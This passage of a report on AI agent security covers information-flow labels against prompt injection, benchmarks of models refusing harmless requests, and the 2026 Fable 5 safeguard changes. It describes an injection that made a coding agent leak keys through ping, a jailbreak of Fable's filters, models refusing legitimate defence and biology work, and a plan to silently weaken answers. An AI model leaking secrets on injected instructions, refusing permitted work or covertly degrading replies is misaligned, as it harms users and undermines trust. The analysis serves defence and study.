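The personnel email probably had no effect on the answer "3 pm on Thursday". *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to test whether it did. The model answers from all twelve emails. The system then calculates how likely the model would be to give the same answer from only the eleven that the team may read. If the answer is nearly as likely, within a set tolerance, the model runs again on the eleven emails. The system returns this new answer with the team's label and discards the old one.

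The second run makes mistakes fairly safe. If the system wrongly treats the personnel email as irrelevant, Ana gets a worse answer, but one written by a model that never received the email. A small leak remains, because whether the system can lower the label depends partly on the confidential email's contents.

The tests used Llama 2, a family of models from 2023. Of 40 short conversations, 20 had a label that could safely be lowered. The method lowered it in 17 of them with the smaller model and 19 with the larger. Asking the model which documents had mattered lowered the label in 9 with the smaller model and 16 with the larger. The method did less well on news articles. Among the questions where the label could be improved, it found the right one for 57% with the smaller model and 39% with the larger.

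The amount of computation depends on the labels. With only two levels, the system needs one comparison and one extra run. If each of the twelve emails had its own list of readers, there could be 4,096 combinations to consider. An attacker can also add distracting text that keeps the label high, which makes the agent less useful.

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids searching through combinations. Software numbers the passages in the context, and a second language model, the judge, lists those that the agent needs for its next step. The system joins the labels of the listed passages and masks everything with a stricter label. The agent uses what is left to choose its next tool call. If the tool's rules don't permit the resulting label, the system asks the user to confirm. In Ana's case, the judge should list the fourth email, and the system would then mask the twelfth.

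They also tried a graded measure of influence in place of the judge. A small open model computes attention scores, which estimate how much harder it would be to predict the agent's output without a given passage. The scores run from 0 to 1, and the scores for related and unrelated data overlap. Between 74% and 86% of the scores for unrelated data were below 0.2. For related data, 14% of the scores were below 0.2 when the agent ran on GPT-4o, and 44% were when it ran on Claude. A classifier trained on the scores was right 81% of the time on test data.

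An estimated score would be a poor basis for releasing a secret. Al-Saleh and Crandall's prototype attached a number to each byte and lowered these estimates directly, so an error could let marked data through. In RTBAS, the score only determines which passages to mask, so an error leads to a worse answer or an unnecessary question to the user.

On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its rules. One attack in the office tasks got through because it was in text that the researchers had labelled as trusted. Without an attack, the version using a judge completed 10% fewer tasks, and the version using attention scores completed 7.4% fewer. The drop was largest on Slack tasks, with completion rates of 22% and 33%, because many of them require the agent to act on what it reads on untrusted websites. RTBAS skipped every forbidden call in these runs instead of asking a user, so the results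 probably understate how many tasks it could complete. Both versions roughly doubled the time and cost of a banking task.

### Who may release the rest

Masking can't help when the task needs the restricted data. An agent can't pay for a flight without sending the card number to the airline, so someone or something has to release the number.

| What releases the data | Main advantage | Main weakness |
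|---|---|---|
| A person who confirms each case | May know facts that no label records | May approve without reading |
| A fixed rule | A reviewer can check it in advance | Covers cases its author did not foresee |
| A one-time permission for an exact message | Nobody can reuse it for other data | Every message needs a new decision |
| A language model as judge | Can read far more than a person | The text under review can manipulate it |

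A user who clicks "allow" declassifies the data, or endorses it if the problem is that the data is untrusted. Zhong and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT, required users to confirm every tool call. They argue that constant requests tire people, who then approve without thinking or abandon the system, a problem known as approval fatigue. The numbers alone make this plausible. If a user gets 50 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful one arrives about every 20 days, after hundreds that the user was right to approve.

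There is little evidence of approval fatigue among people who use AI agents. Zhong and colleagues assert that it occurs, as do Costa and colleagues, but neither group measured it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper on how to contain agents, connects human weakness with two of the eleven real attacks it analyzes. But it counts misunderstood prompts and badly configured rules as human weakness, so the two cases don't show that fatigue played a part.

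Zhong and colleagues measured how many needless questions a system asks in 37 test cases they wrote about payments, flights and shopping. A system that always asked did so needlessly in 11 cases, compared with 3 for the version of RTBAS that uses a judge and 6 for the version that uses attention scores. Both versions also failed to ask in 4 cases where they should have. All the cases were designed to involve private data, so the share of needless questions in everyday use could well be higher. No real users took part, and nobody knows whether people read the other questions more carefully when they get 3 needless ones instead of 11.

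A careful user also needs an accurate description of what the agent is about to release. The judge identified exactly the right categories of private data for 70% of tool calls, and the attention scores did so for 57%. In the remaining cases, a user might agree to share a card number without knowing that the agent would send an address too.

Even an attentive user may have no right to approve the release of a secret. The secret in the twelfth email belongs to the personnel department and the sick colleague, but the assistant would ask Ana. Her approval would not be enough in Myers and Liskov's model, where each owner can remove only its own restriction. Her incentives are also the reverse of the government official's. She bears all the inconvenience of a blocked message and little of the harm from a leak, which pushes her toward approving too much.

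Fixed rules apply the same way every time, so a mistake in one can affect every case it covers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but not before running `ping`, which checks whether another computer is reachable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an attacker could hide instructions in a code file that made the agent read secret keys and put them in the address it pinged. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server.

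A narrower permission, such as the single-use releases in *Agent libOS*, would have prevented this, because permission to contact one site doesn't let an agent send keys to another. But someone has to grant every permission, and if that is the user, they will get at least as many requests as in the systems that tire people, although each approval can do less damage.

Using a language model as the judge avoids that burden, but letting its judgment lower a label directly is dangerous. When Siddiqui and colleagues asked the larger Llama model which documents it had used, about 11% of the reductions left out a needed label. Their own method made almost as many such errors, 9.5%, but the second run kept those errors from exposing restricted text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for treating the model as an untrusted component throughout. Under this design, the model may propose an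 action, but separate software decides whether the policy permits it, and nothing the agent reads can expand its permissions.

### Endorsement out of an attacker's reach

An attacker may also try to make an agent release data at the wrong moment. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to prevent one form of this. Suppose an agent's program contains these lines:

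```
if email_is_urgent:
    account = endorse(account_in_email)
```

An outsider can make the program reach the second line by writing "urgent" in an email. Most languages would then treat the account number as trusted, but in LLMbda it stays untrusted, because the result of an endorsement can never be more trusted than the data that led the program to that endorsement. For the same reason, endorsements have no effect in code that a model writes after reading an attacker's text. This rule resembles robust declassification, which keeps attackers from influencing a release of secrets. Endorsement also doesn't change secrecy, so an endorsed password is still secret.

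An attacker could get around the rule if an earlier endorsement had already marked the harmful text as trusted. Garby and colleagues suggest permanently marking everything the program has endorsed and blocking any second endorsement of it. They have not yet proved exactly what this guarantees.

Garby and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that secret data can't influence public results in any LLMbda program, except through whether the program finishes. Proofs matter here because trackers are easy to get wrong. CaMeL, an earlier system in which a model writes the agent's plan as code, labels a variable only on the branch the program takes. They also showed that Fenton's trick from the 1970s, which hides a secret in the branch not taken, works against CaMeL. CaMeL also retries failed plans in a loop that its tracker doesn't cover. Whether a plan was blocked can reveal one bit of a secret,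 and an attacker can use the loop to collect more bits with each attempt.

LLMbda was tested with a banking agent. The model writes a plan, including any endorsements, and tests it on invented data. Only the finished plan runs on real accounts and files, so an attacker's text can't add an endorsement. The agent attempted 16 AgentDojo tasks three times each. With Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus, it completed 36 of the 48 attempts when plans could include endorsements and 30 when they could not. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 31 and 26. CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 with its rules on, partly because those rules are stricter. The samples are small, and the margins of error on most of these rates exceed 20 percentage points.

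Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. That figure makes the labels look slightly more effective than they are, since two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack required steps that would never appear in a plan written in advance. Both successes came from the 423 runs where the attack had a real chance, and both happened the same way. The user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the contents with a different payment request. With endorsement switched off, the agent blocks this attack but also can't pay a genuine bill from a file.

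## Tests of AI models that refuse harmless requests

An information-flow monitor relies on labels already attached to data, but a question typed into a chatbot has no label, so the developer's safeguards have to predict from the text whether an answer could do harm. When a wrong prediction leads the system to refuse a harmless request, researchers call it over-refusal. *OR-Bench* (2024), a large test of this behavior, uses a definition that several developers share, in which the model declines even though a safe and plausible answer is possible.

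### Several places to refuse

A request to a commercial model can fail at several points. A safety classifier, which is a smaller AI system, may block it before the model starts. The model may decline because it was trained to avoid certain subjects. Another classifier may check the answer and block it. The provider's API, the interface through which outside software reaches the model, may also apply its own rules, and it usually reports any block as a short error.

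Each layer can add false positives. Suppose the first classifier wrongly stops 1% of harmless requests, the model 2% and the second classifier 1%. If these errors are independent, the layers together stop 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99, or just under 4%. If the model would also refuse every harmless request that the classifiers stop, the total is 2%.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes requests blocked by a classifier from those declined by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 itself. On the hardest harmless prompts in OR-Bench, the classifier blocked 17.4% and the model declined another 6.2%. Retraining the model without changing the classifier could have removed only about a quarter of these refusals.

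Outsiders often can't test each layer of safeguards separately. If a request is blocked before it reaches the model, they can't see how the model would have responded, and the error message seldom shows which safeguard blocked it. Needless refusals are a bigger problem for agents, because one refusal can end a long task. If each of 20 steps has an independent 1% chance of a needless refusal, and any refusal ends the task, about 18% of harmless tasks will fail.

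### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter flags 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would flag 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 1 flagged request in 100 would be harmful.

A filter can be good even if only 1% of the requests it blocks are harmful. A blocked request is still about 100 times as likely to be harmful as an average one, and an honest user's request has only a 1% chance of being blocked. If releasing something harmful is 999 times as bad as restricting something harmless, the threshold for blocking is a 0.1% chance of harm, well below 1%. Catching every harmful request would barely change the share of blocked requests that are harmful, but cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 9%.

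Tests of over-refusal can't measure this share, because test designers choose the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. They also look for harmless prompts that models are likely to refuse, so a model that refuses 20% of them may refuse a far smaller percentage of everyday questions.

### Questions that only sound dangerous

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions written by hand, 25 for each of ten ways in which a safe question can resemble an unsafe one. One example is where to buy a can of coke. It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts that differ as little as possible, so "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". With its original standing instructions, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without those instructions, it fully refused 14%. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about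 the private details of fictional characters.

OR-Bench replaced handwritten questions with an automated pipeline that produced 80,000 prompts. Across 32 models, those that rejected more of the toxic prompts also tended to reject more of the harmless ones.

XSTest is now so easy that it no longer distinguishes between leading models. In the 2026 tests that included Opus 5, models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of its safe questions. On FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals, refusal rates ranged from 15.2% to 45.2%. Developers have largely stopped models from refusing simple questions, such as one about a can of coke, but have not fixed the harder cases.

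### Students defending a network

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied requests that people had typed while doing real work. All 2,390 came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024. Together they refused 12.2% of the requests, but the rate depended heavily on the task:

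| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analyzing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Looking for weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an attack | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. Telling the models about the competition or about permission did not reduce refusals. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization and 11.6% of those that did not. They refused 50% of requests that had both an alarming word and a mention of authorization, but judging by the paper's percentages, there were only about ten such requests.

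To test whether the mention caused refusals, the researchers removed it from the refused requests and sent them again. The refusal rate for the group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same request differently on a second try, and retrying only the refused requests cannot raise the rate.

Campbell and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm unable to". In a check of 200 answers, this method classified 50% as refusals, while human readers classified 35% as refusals, so the published rates are probably too high. Phrase matching can also undercount refusals. In the tests of Opus 5, it gave a refusal rate of 7.0%, while judges who read the answers found 11.5%.

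Every request was legitimate in the sense that a student made it for a permitted competition, but the text didn't always look harmless. In one refused request, a student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, and an attacker could have asked for the same thing.

### Biology tasks with hidden hazards

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on whole research tasks, most of them with data files. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional ones that conceal a threat. One routine task is a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin and are useful for developing antivenom. One of the fictional tasks is a request for help producing an unnamed protein, and only the attached file shows that it is toxic.

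The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, giving each combination three attempts at every task. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the threats. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than threats. Most refusals came from the providers' filters. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, while the model itself declined 4%.

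The design partly explains why routine work did worse. Routine tasks were full of words like "pathogen", while the threats were written to avoid obvious warning signs and put the danger in the data. The result is still useful, since a real attacker would do the same, but it doesn't show that filters in general let threats through more readily than honest research.

Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more threats, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues infer that the wording triggers both kinds of refusal. But the correlation alone doesn't show this, because a strict filter would refuse more of everything, whatever triggered it.

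In *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, LatchBio, which helped create the benchmark, tested classifiers separately from other safeguards. It ran six publicly available classifiers on 33 of the threats and 40 of the routine tasks. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, 76%, but refused 55% of the routine tasks. Four of the six rejected a diagnostic test for Ebola, which Llama Guard labelled as misuse of a code interpreter. These classifiers are not the ones that protect the leading commercial models, and most of their developers did not train them specifically for biology.

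### Why the refusal rate misranks models

A high refusal rate doesn't show that a model can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, since a model that refuses everything would also have one. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) therefore varies the danger while keeping the task the same. Its 141 prompts form 47 groups of three. In one group, each prompt asks for a plan to design a protein that binds to a target. The target is a human protein in the benign version, a tuberculosis protein in the borderline version and a bacterial toxin in the dual-use version (one where the work could serve good or harmful ends). The study ran each prompt five times on each of 19 models.

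The researchers scored the models with Youden's J, a measure from medical testing:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

A perfect J score is 1, and a model that refuses dual-use and benign prompts equally often scores 0. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of the dual-use prompts and 3.0% of the benign ones, so its J is 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787.

| Model | Dual-use refused | Benign refused | J |
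|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.787 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 32.9% | 0.671 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 76.6% | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.0% | 3.8% | 0.132 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.038 |

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused the most prompts overall but hardly distinguished between them. Grok ranked seventh by overall refusal rate and first by J.

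J also has a weakness, because it gives a percentage point of missed dual-use prompts the same weight as a point of needless refusals. Grok missed 18.3% of the dual-use prompts and Opus 4.5 missed none. If missed prompts count twice as much as needless refusals, Grok's weighted errors total 39.6 and those of Opus 4.5 total 32.9, which reverses their ranking. A developer who fears a biological attack could reasonably use a much larger weight than two.

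The ranking also depends on what a model ought to refuse. A protein that binds to a toxin could become an antidote, so answering a dual-use prompt is not clearly a mistake. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 openly harmful prompts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of them. If these replace the dual-use prompts in the formula, Gemini's J rises from 0.132 to 0.922.

### Three groups of requests

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, sorts 542 prompts by who should receive an answer. Models should refuse to answer 249 of them for anyone, with a narrow exception for researchers who test the safeguards. They should answer 149 only for verified scientists and 144 for anybody. The prompts reserved for scientists cover subjects such as general methods of engineering viruses, which many laboratories need and an attacker could misuse.

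The researchers tested 52 models as an unverified member of the public would use them, so the models should have refused the first two groups of prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of those prompts, the most of any model, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. Most models answered more than 98% of the prompts open to everybody, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. Their needless refusals were concentrated in safe questions on sensitive subjects, such as the history of biological weapons programs, rather than ordinary biology.

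Marshall and colleagues conclude that over-refusal affects only a minority of models. Weidener and colleagues found it to be severe in several, and the two tests sometimes give very different results for the same model. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of RefusalBench's benign prompts but about 2% or less of BioTIER's. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% and about 2% or less, respectively. BioTIER's open questions are mostly short and conceptual, while RefusalBench's prompts call for detailed design plans. The researchers may also have accessed the models through different providers with different filters. Neither result is a general rate of over-refusal in biology.

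Much depends on who wrote the prompts and how they decided which ones were harmless.

| Test | Who wrote the prompts | Why a prompt counts as harmless | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | The researchers | They judged it clearly safe | Röttger and colleagues |
| Defensive Refusal Bias | Students in a competition | The competition permitted the work | Campbell and colleagues |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | 14 experts | It resembles published research | Wintermute and colleagues |
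| RefusalBench | Templates filled from protein databases | The target is a human protein with no biosecurity flag | Weidener and colleagues |
| BioTIER | 15 experts | Reviewers agreed on it after three rounds | Marshall and colleagues |

Some of the researchers behind these tests also have a stake in the results. Patrick Boyle, a senior author of BioSecBench-Refusal who works at the biotechnology company American Wetware, described his daily experience of using leading models for bioengineering as "one of frustration", according to LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*. SecureBio exists to prevent biological disasters, and several AI companies helped pay for BioTIER's development, though BioTIER reports that funders had no role in its content. Wintermute and colleagues warn that their routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", so a refusal shows that a model is strict but doesn't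 prove that it made a mistake. BioTIER tests only single questions in English, and none of the five tests measures how much a needless refusal harms the person who asked.

### Words or purpose

Critics often argue that models react to alarming words and ignore what the user is trying to do. Röttger and colleagues concluded in 2023 that models were too sensitive to particular words. The classifiers that flag harmless requests because they contain the word "Ebola" have the same fault.

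Lists of words explain much less about refusals by the leading models. Campbell and colleagues trained one program to predict refusals from alarming terms and mentions of authorization, and another from a numerical summary of each request's meaning. Given one refused request and one answered request, the first program would identify the refused one about 57% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The second would do so about 83% of the time.

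Refusal rates also depend on the type of task. Anthropic's models refused 83.6% of RefusalBench's requests to design enzymes but only 10.1% of its requests to predict a protein's structure, though all of these requests concerned harmless human proteins. *ABC-Bench* (2026) hid the purpose of a task that involved evading the safety checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused the task every time, though a search for obvious words would have missed it.

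The better-supported criticism is that safeguards respond to how closely a request resembles dangerous work, and honest and malicious requests can resemble it equally. For example, a defender who asks how a piece of malware survives a restart needs the same explanation as someone who wants to write malware.

Developers can reply that no safeguard could determine a request's purpose from its text, because an attacker can type the same words as a defender and falsely claim permission. Such claims may even make a request more likely to be harmful. Suppose 6% of honest users mention authorization and 60% of attackers do. The 60% is only an illustration, because none of these studies measured how often attackers make such claims. If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful overall, about 1 in 1,000 of those that mention authorization is harmful. Refusing more of them would then be sensible, even if it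 seems unfair to the honest users.

RefusalBench found a similar effect in one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model refused 61.7% of a sample of benign prompts when its standing instructions described the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work, and 41.7% when the instructions were neutral. Programs that verify researchers try to replace such claims with evidence, but Marshall and colleagues point out that checking someone's identity doesn't establish their intent.

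The reply is convincing for requests whose answers would help an attacker as much as an honest user. It doesn't justify refusing to explain how to kill a Python process, because that answer is harmless whoever receives it. That refusal is an error rather than a cautious choice, and a better classifier could avoid it without knowing anything about the user.

### Whether over-refusal has grown

Newer versions of a model have sometimes refused more and sometimes less. These comparisons each use the same test for both versions:

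| Earlier and later version | What they refused | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 | Benign prompts in RefusalBench | 32.9% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | Items in GlobeBench | 64.0% | 41.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Items in GlobeBench | 80.2% | 40.9% |

The increase in the first row brought no visible safety benefit on RefusalBench, because Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt. Opus 4.6 behaved almost exactly like 4.5, so the change came with 4.7. It may not have lasted, since on BioTIER, Opus 4.7 refused about 21% of the prompts open to everybody, while Opus 4.6 and the later Opus 4.8 each refused between 11% and 14%.

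*GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well language models can simulate environments in text. The provider's filters blocked many of its items, and the stated reason was nearly always a restriction on cybersecurity content. The rates for later versions are much lower, but still high for a test that wasn't designed to measure over-refusal. Some items may have been blocked correctly, so the lower rates show that the filter became looser, but not necessarily more accurate.

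Results are also mixed for other model families. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked openly available models to answer as people from various social groups. Later versions of Llama and Alibaba's Qwen made fewer needless refusals than earlier ones, while Google's Gemma 2 made many more than the first Gemma. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), newer GPT and Claude models refused less than their predecessors, but the prompts were meant to provoke harmful answers, so fewer refusals could also mean weaker protection.

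A developer can also change the safeguards without changing the model's name. SecureBio's researchers tested four models in May 2026 and again on July 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of restricted prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, apparently because Google had added an API filter, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. The share of open prompts that each of these two models answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. Google had made its model much stricter about dangerous biology with almost no increase in over-refusal, at least on the harmless questions SecureBio chose.

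## Claude Fable 5: safeguards tightened and loosened in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government repeatedly changed the restrictions on a family of models that began with Claude Fable 5. Fable has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic offers with fewer restrictions to organizations it has vetted. Any difference in their behavior therefore comes from the safeguards.

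| Date | Change | Who decided | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch with nearly all biology blocked and a wide safety margin in cybersecurity | Anthropic | Its own tests of the model's abilities |
| June 11 | Visible limits replace hidden ones on AI-development work | Anthropic | Public criticism |
| June 12 | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | A bypass reported by Amazon researchers |
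| June 30 | End of the controls, with a stricter cybersecurity classifier | US government and Anthropic | About two weeks of joint review |
| August 7 | Narrower biology safeguards | Anthropic | Expert comments and its own tests |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 may look for weaknesses in source code | Anthropic | Its own tests and those of outside contractors |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 blocks fewer requests | Anthropic | Its own early tests |

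### A cautious launch

Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that it was no longer certain this was enough. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a simple virus used in gene therapy. It beat models built specifically for proteins, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

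Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a crude biology filter that sent most questions about biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In cybersecurity, it set a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch and acknowledged that this would frustrate honest users. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), published on launch day, the company expected to divert fewer harmless requests as testing continued.

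Outsiders tested whether the safeguards let harmful requests through. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays for reported flaws, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Another partner tried harmful requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of the requests. The launch announcement mentions no outside test of whether the safeguards also blocked harmless requests.

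Users soon gave examples. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, as saying the model rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". The security researcher Matt Suiche said a request to write secure code set off the safeguards.

### From a written rule to a blocked request

Anthropic trains the biology classifier using written rules that it calls a constitution, which is separate from the constitution for the Claude models. Staff write the rules, produce examples that follow them, and train the classifier on those examples. The rules resemble a government classification guide, since one decision about a subject determines the label on a great many later requests. To lift a restriction for everyone, Anthropic has to rewrite the rules and retrain the classifier.

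Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a technical report published with the model, describes two stages of cybersecurity safeguards. First, a small program called a probe examines the model's internal activity on every request and passes on anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then reads what the probe passes on, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block it.

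After Fable 5 returned from its suspension, Anthropic published the four categories it uses for cybersecurity requests:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits (code that uses a weakness to break in) | Block until there are better ways to identify legitimate users |
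| Low-risk dual use | Finding weaknesses that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known weaknesses, reading logs | Allow, apart from mistakes and the safety margin |

The safety margin covers much of the third category and some of the fourth. It catches harmful requests that look milder than they are, and it also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behavior, and if that behavior lies inside the margin, it was probably harmless anyway.

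In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to an Opus model, and the user sees which model answered. Software that connects to Fable directly gets a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has set up a fallback.

Falling back to an older model instead of refusing makes a wide margin easier to defend. Suppose a needless refusal causes a loss of 1 and a harmful answer causes a loss of 999. Blocking is then worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeds 0.1%. If the older model's answer is 90% as useful to an honest user, a needless block causes a loss of only 0.1. If the older model would also give an attacker half of the help, blocking prevents only half of the harm. The threshold falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 499.5), or about 0.02%, so the developer can reasonably block requests with a fifth of the risk. These figures are invented, and the 90% would be too high for a biologist who needs exactly the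 ability that the older model lacks.

### What "under 5% of sessions" measured

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Some people took this for an error rate. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US described it as "a roughly 5% false-positive rate" and said that legitimate security prompts had triggered the safeguards significantly more often in his company's tests.

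The two figures don't conflict, because the 5% includes correct blocks as well as needless ones and counts sessions, which can each contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests with the same independent chance of a fallback, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests.

An average over all users also doesn't show which users get blocked. If biologists accounted for 2% of sessions and every one of those sessions had a fallback, they would add only two percentage points to the overall rate, so Fable could be nearly useless for their work and still meet the reported figure.

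### Limits that users could not see

Anthropic also limited Fable's help with building frontier language models, including work on training systems and AI chip design. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic (2026) explained that it did not want to speed up other developers whose models might pose similar risks with weaker safeguards.

At first these limits were invisible to users. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted the original system card, under which Fable would keep answering but less effectively, through methods that included changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Willison, a software developer, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research Anthropic disliked.

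A hidden limit is worse for an honest user than a refusal. An engineer who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the safeguard or the model's ability caused it, and so has no reason to try another tool or report a mistake. Outsiders also can't easily check the 0.03%. But the argument for secrecy is serious, because someone evading the rules can learn from a visible block when to rephrase. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker learns of each block and can go back and try something else, with up to 400 calls to the model.

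Anthropic backed down within two days. The system card's changelog for June 11 records a new version of the safeguard that visibly falls back to an Opus model, and Anthropic rewrote the description of the limits throughout the document. Willison attributed the reversal to "widespread outrage from the research community". The restriction remained, but users could now see it and complain about mistakes.

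### Nineteen days offline

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. The order took effect immediately and barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

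The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's account does not cover how officials judged the danger. They may have reasoned that the public release depended on the safeguards, that somebody had bypassed them within days, and that nobody yet knew how much further the method would go. Those reasons justify a short suspension more easily than a long one, because testing could show how far the method goes.

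Anthropic then tested whether the bypass had exposed anything new. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had reached only into the safety margin and obtained routine defensive work.

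That finding comes from the company itself, in a dispute that had taken its best product off the market, but others can check it fairly easily because most of the eight models were publicly available. If it is right, blocking this behavior prevented almost no harm, since an attacker could have used another model.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some American organizations on June 26. It lifted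 the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, Anthropic's incentives seem to explain the stricter ones better than the need to prevent attacks does. Anthropic could have lost the whole product again after another embarrassing bypass, while needless blocks would mostly hurt programmers. Anthropic did not say that the new classifier was a condition for lifting the controls. But a company in its position has a reason to overprotect even when it thinks the information is harmless, much like an official who fears blame for a leak.

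The episode also shows how a safety margin can grow. A margin is useful because developers can tolerate small breaches of it. If they have to respond to every small breach by blocking the behavior more firmly, they end up protecting the margin itself and need another margin around it.

As a remedy, Anthropic proposed a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Ratings run from 0 to 4 and depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first factor is rated zero overall. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would probably have been rated zero, although reviewers can raise a rating if they think it understates the risk.

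The rule against lowering a rating pushes ratings upwards, but a later assessment can still produce a lower one. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that let a model discover the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

### Biology in August

Over the following weeks Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier. On August 7 it reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. Fable could now explain lab results and symptoms and help clinicians with more of their work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, which was now the newer Opus 5.

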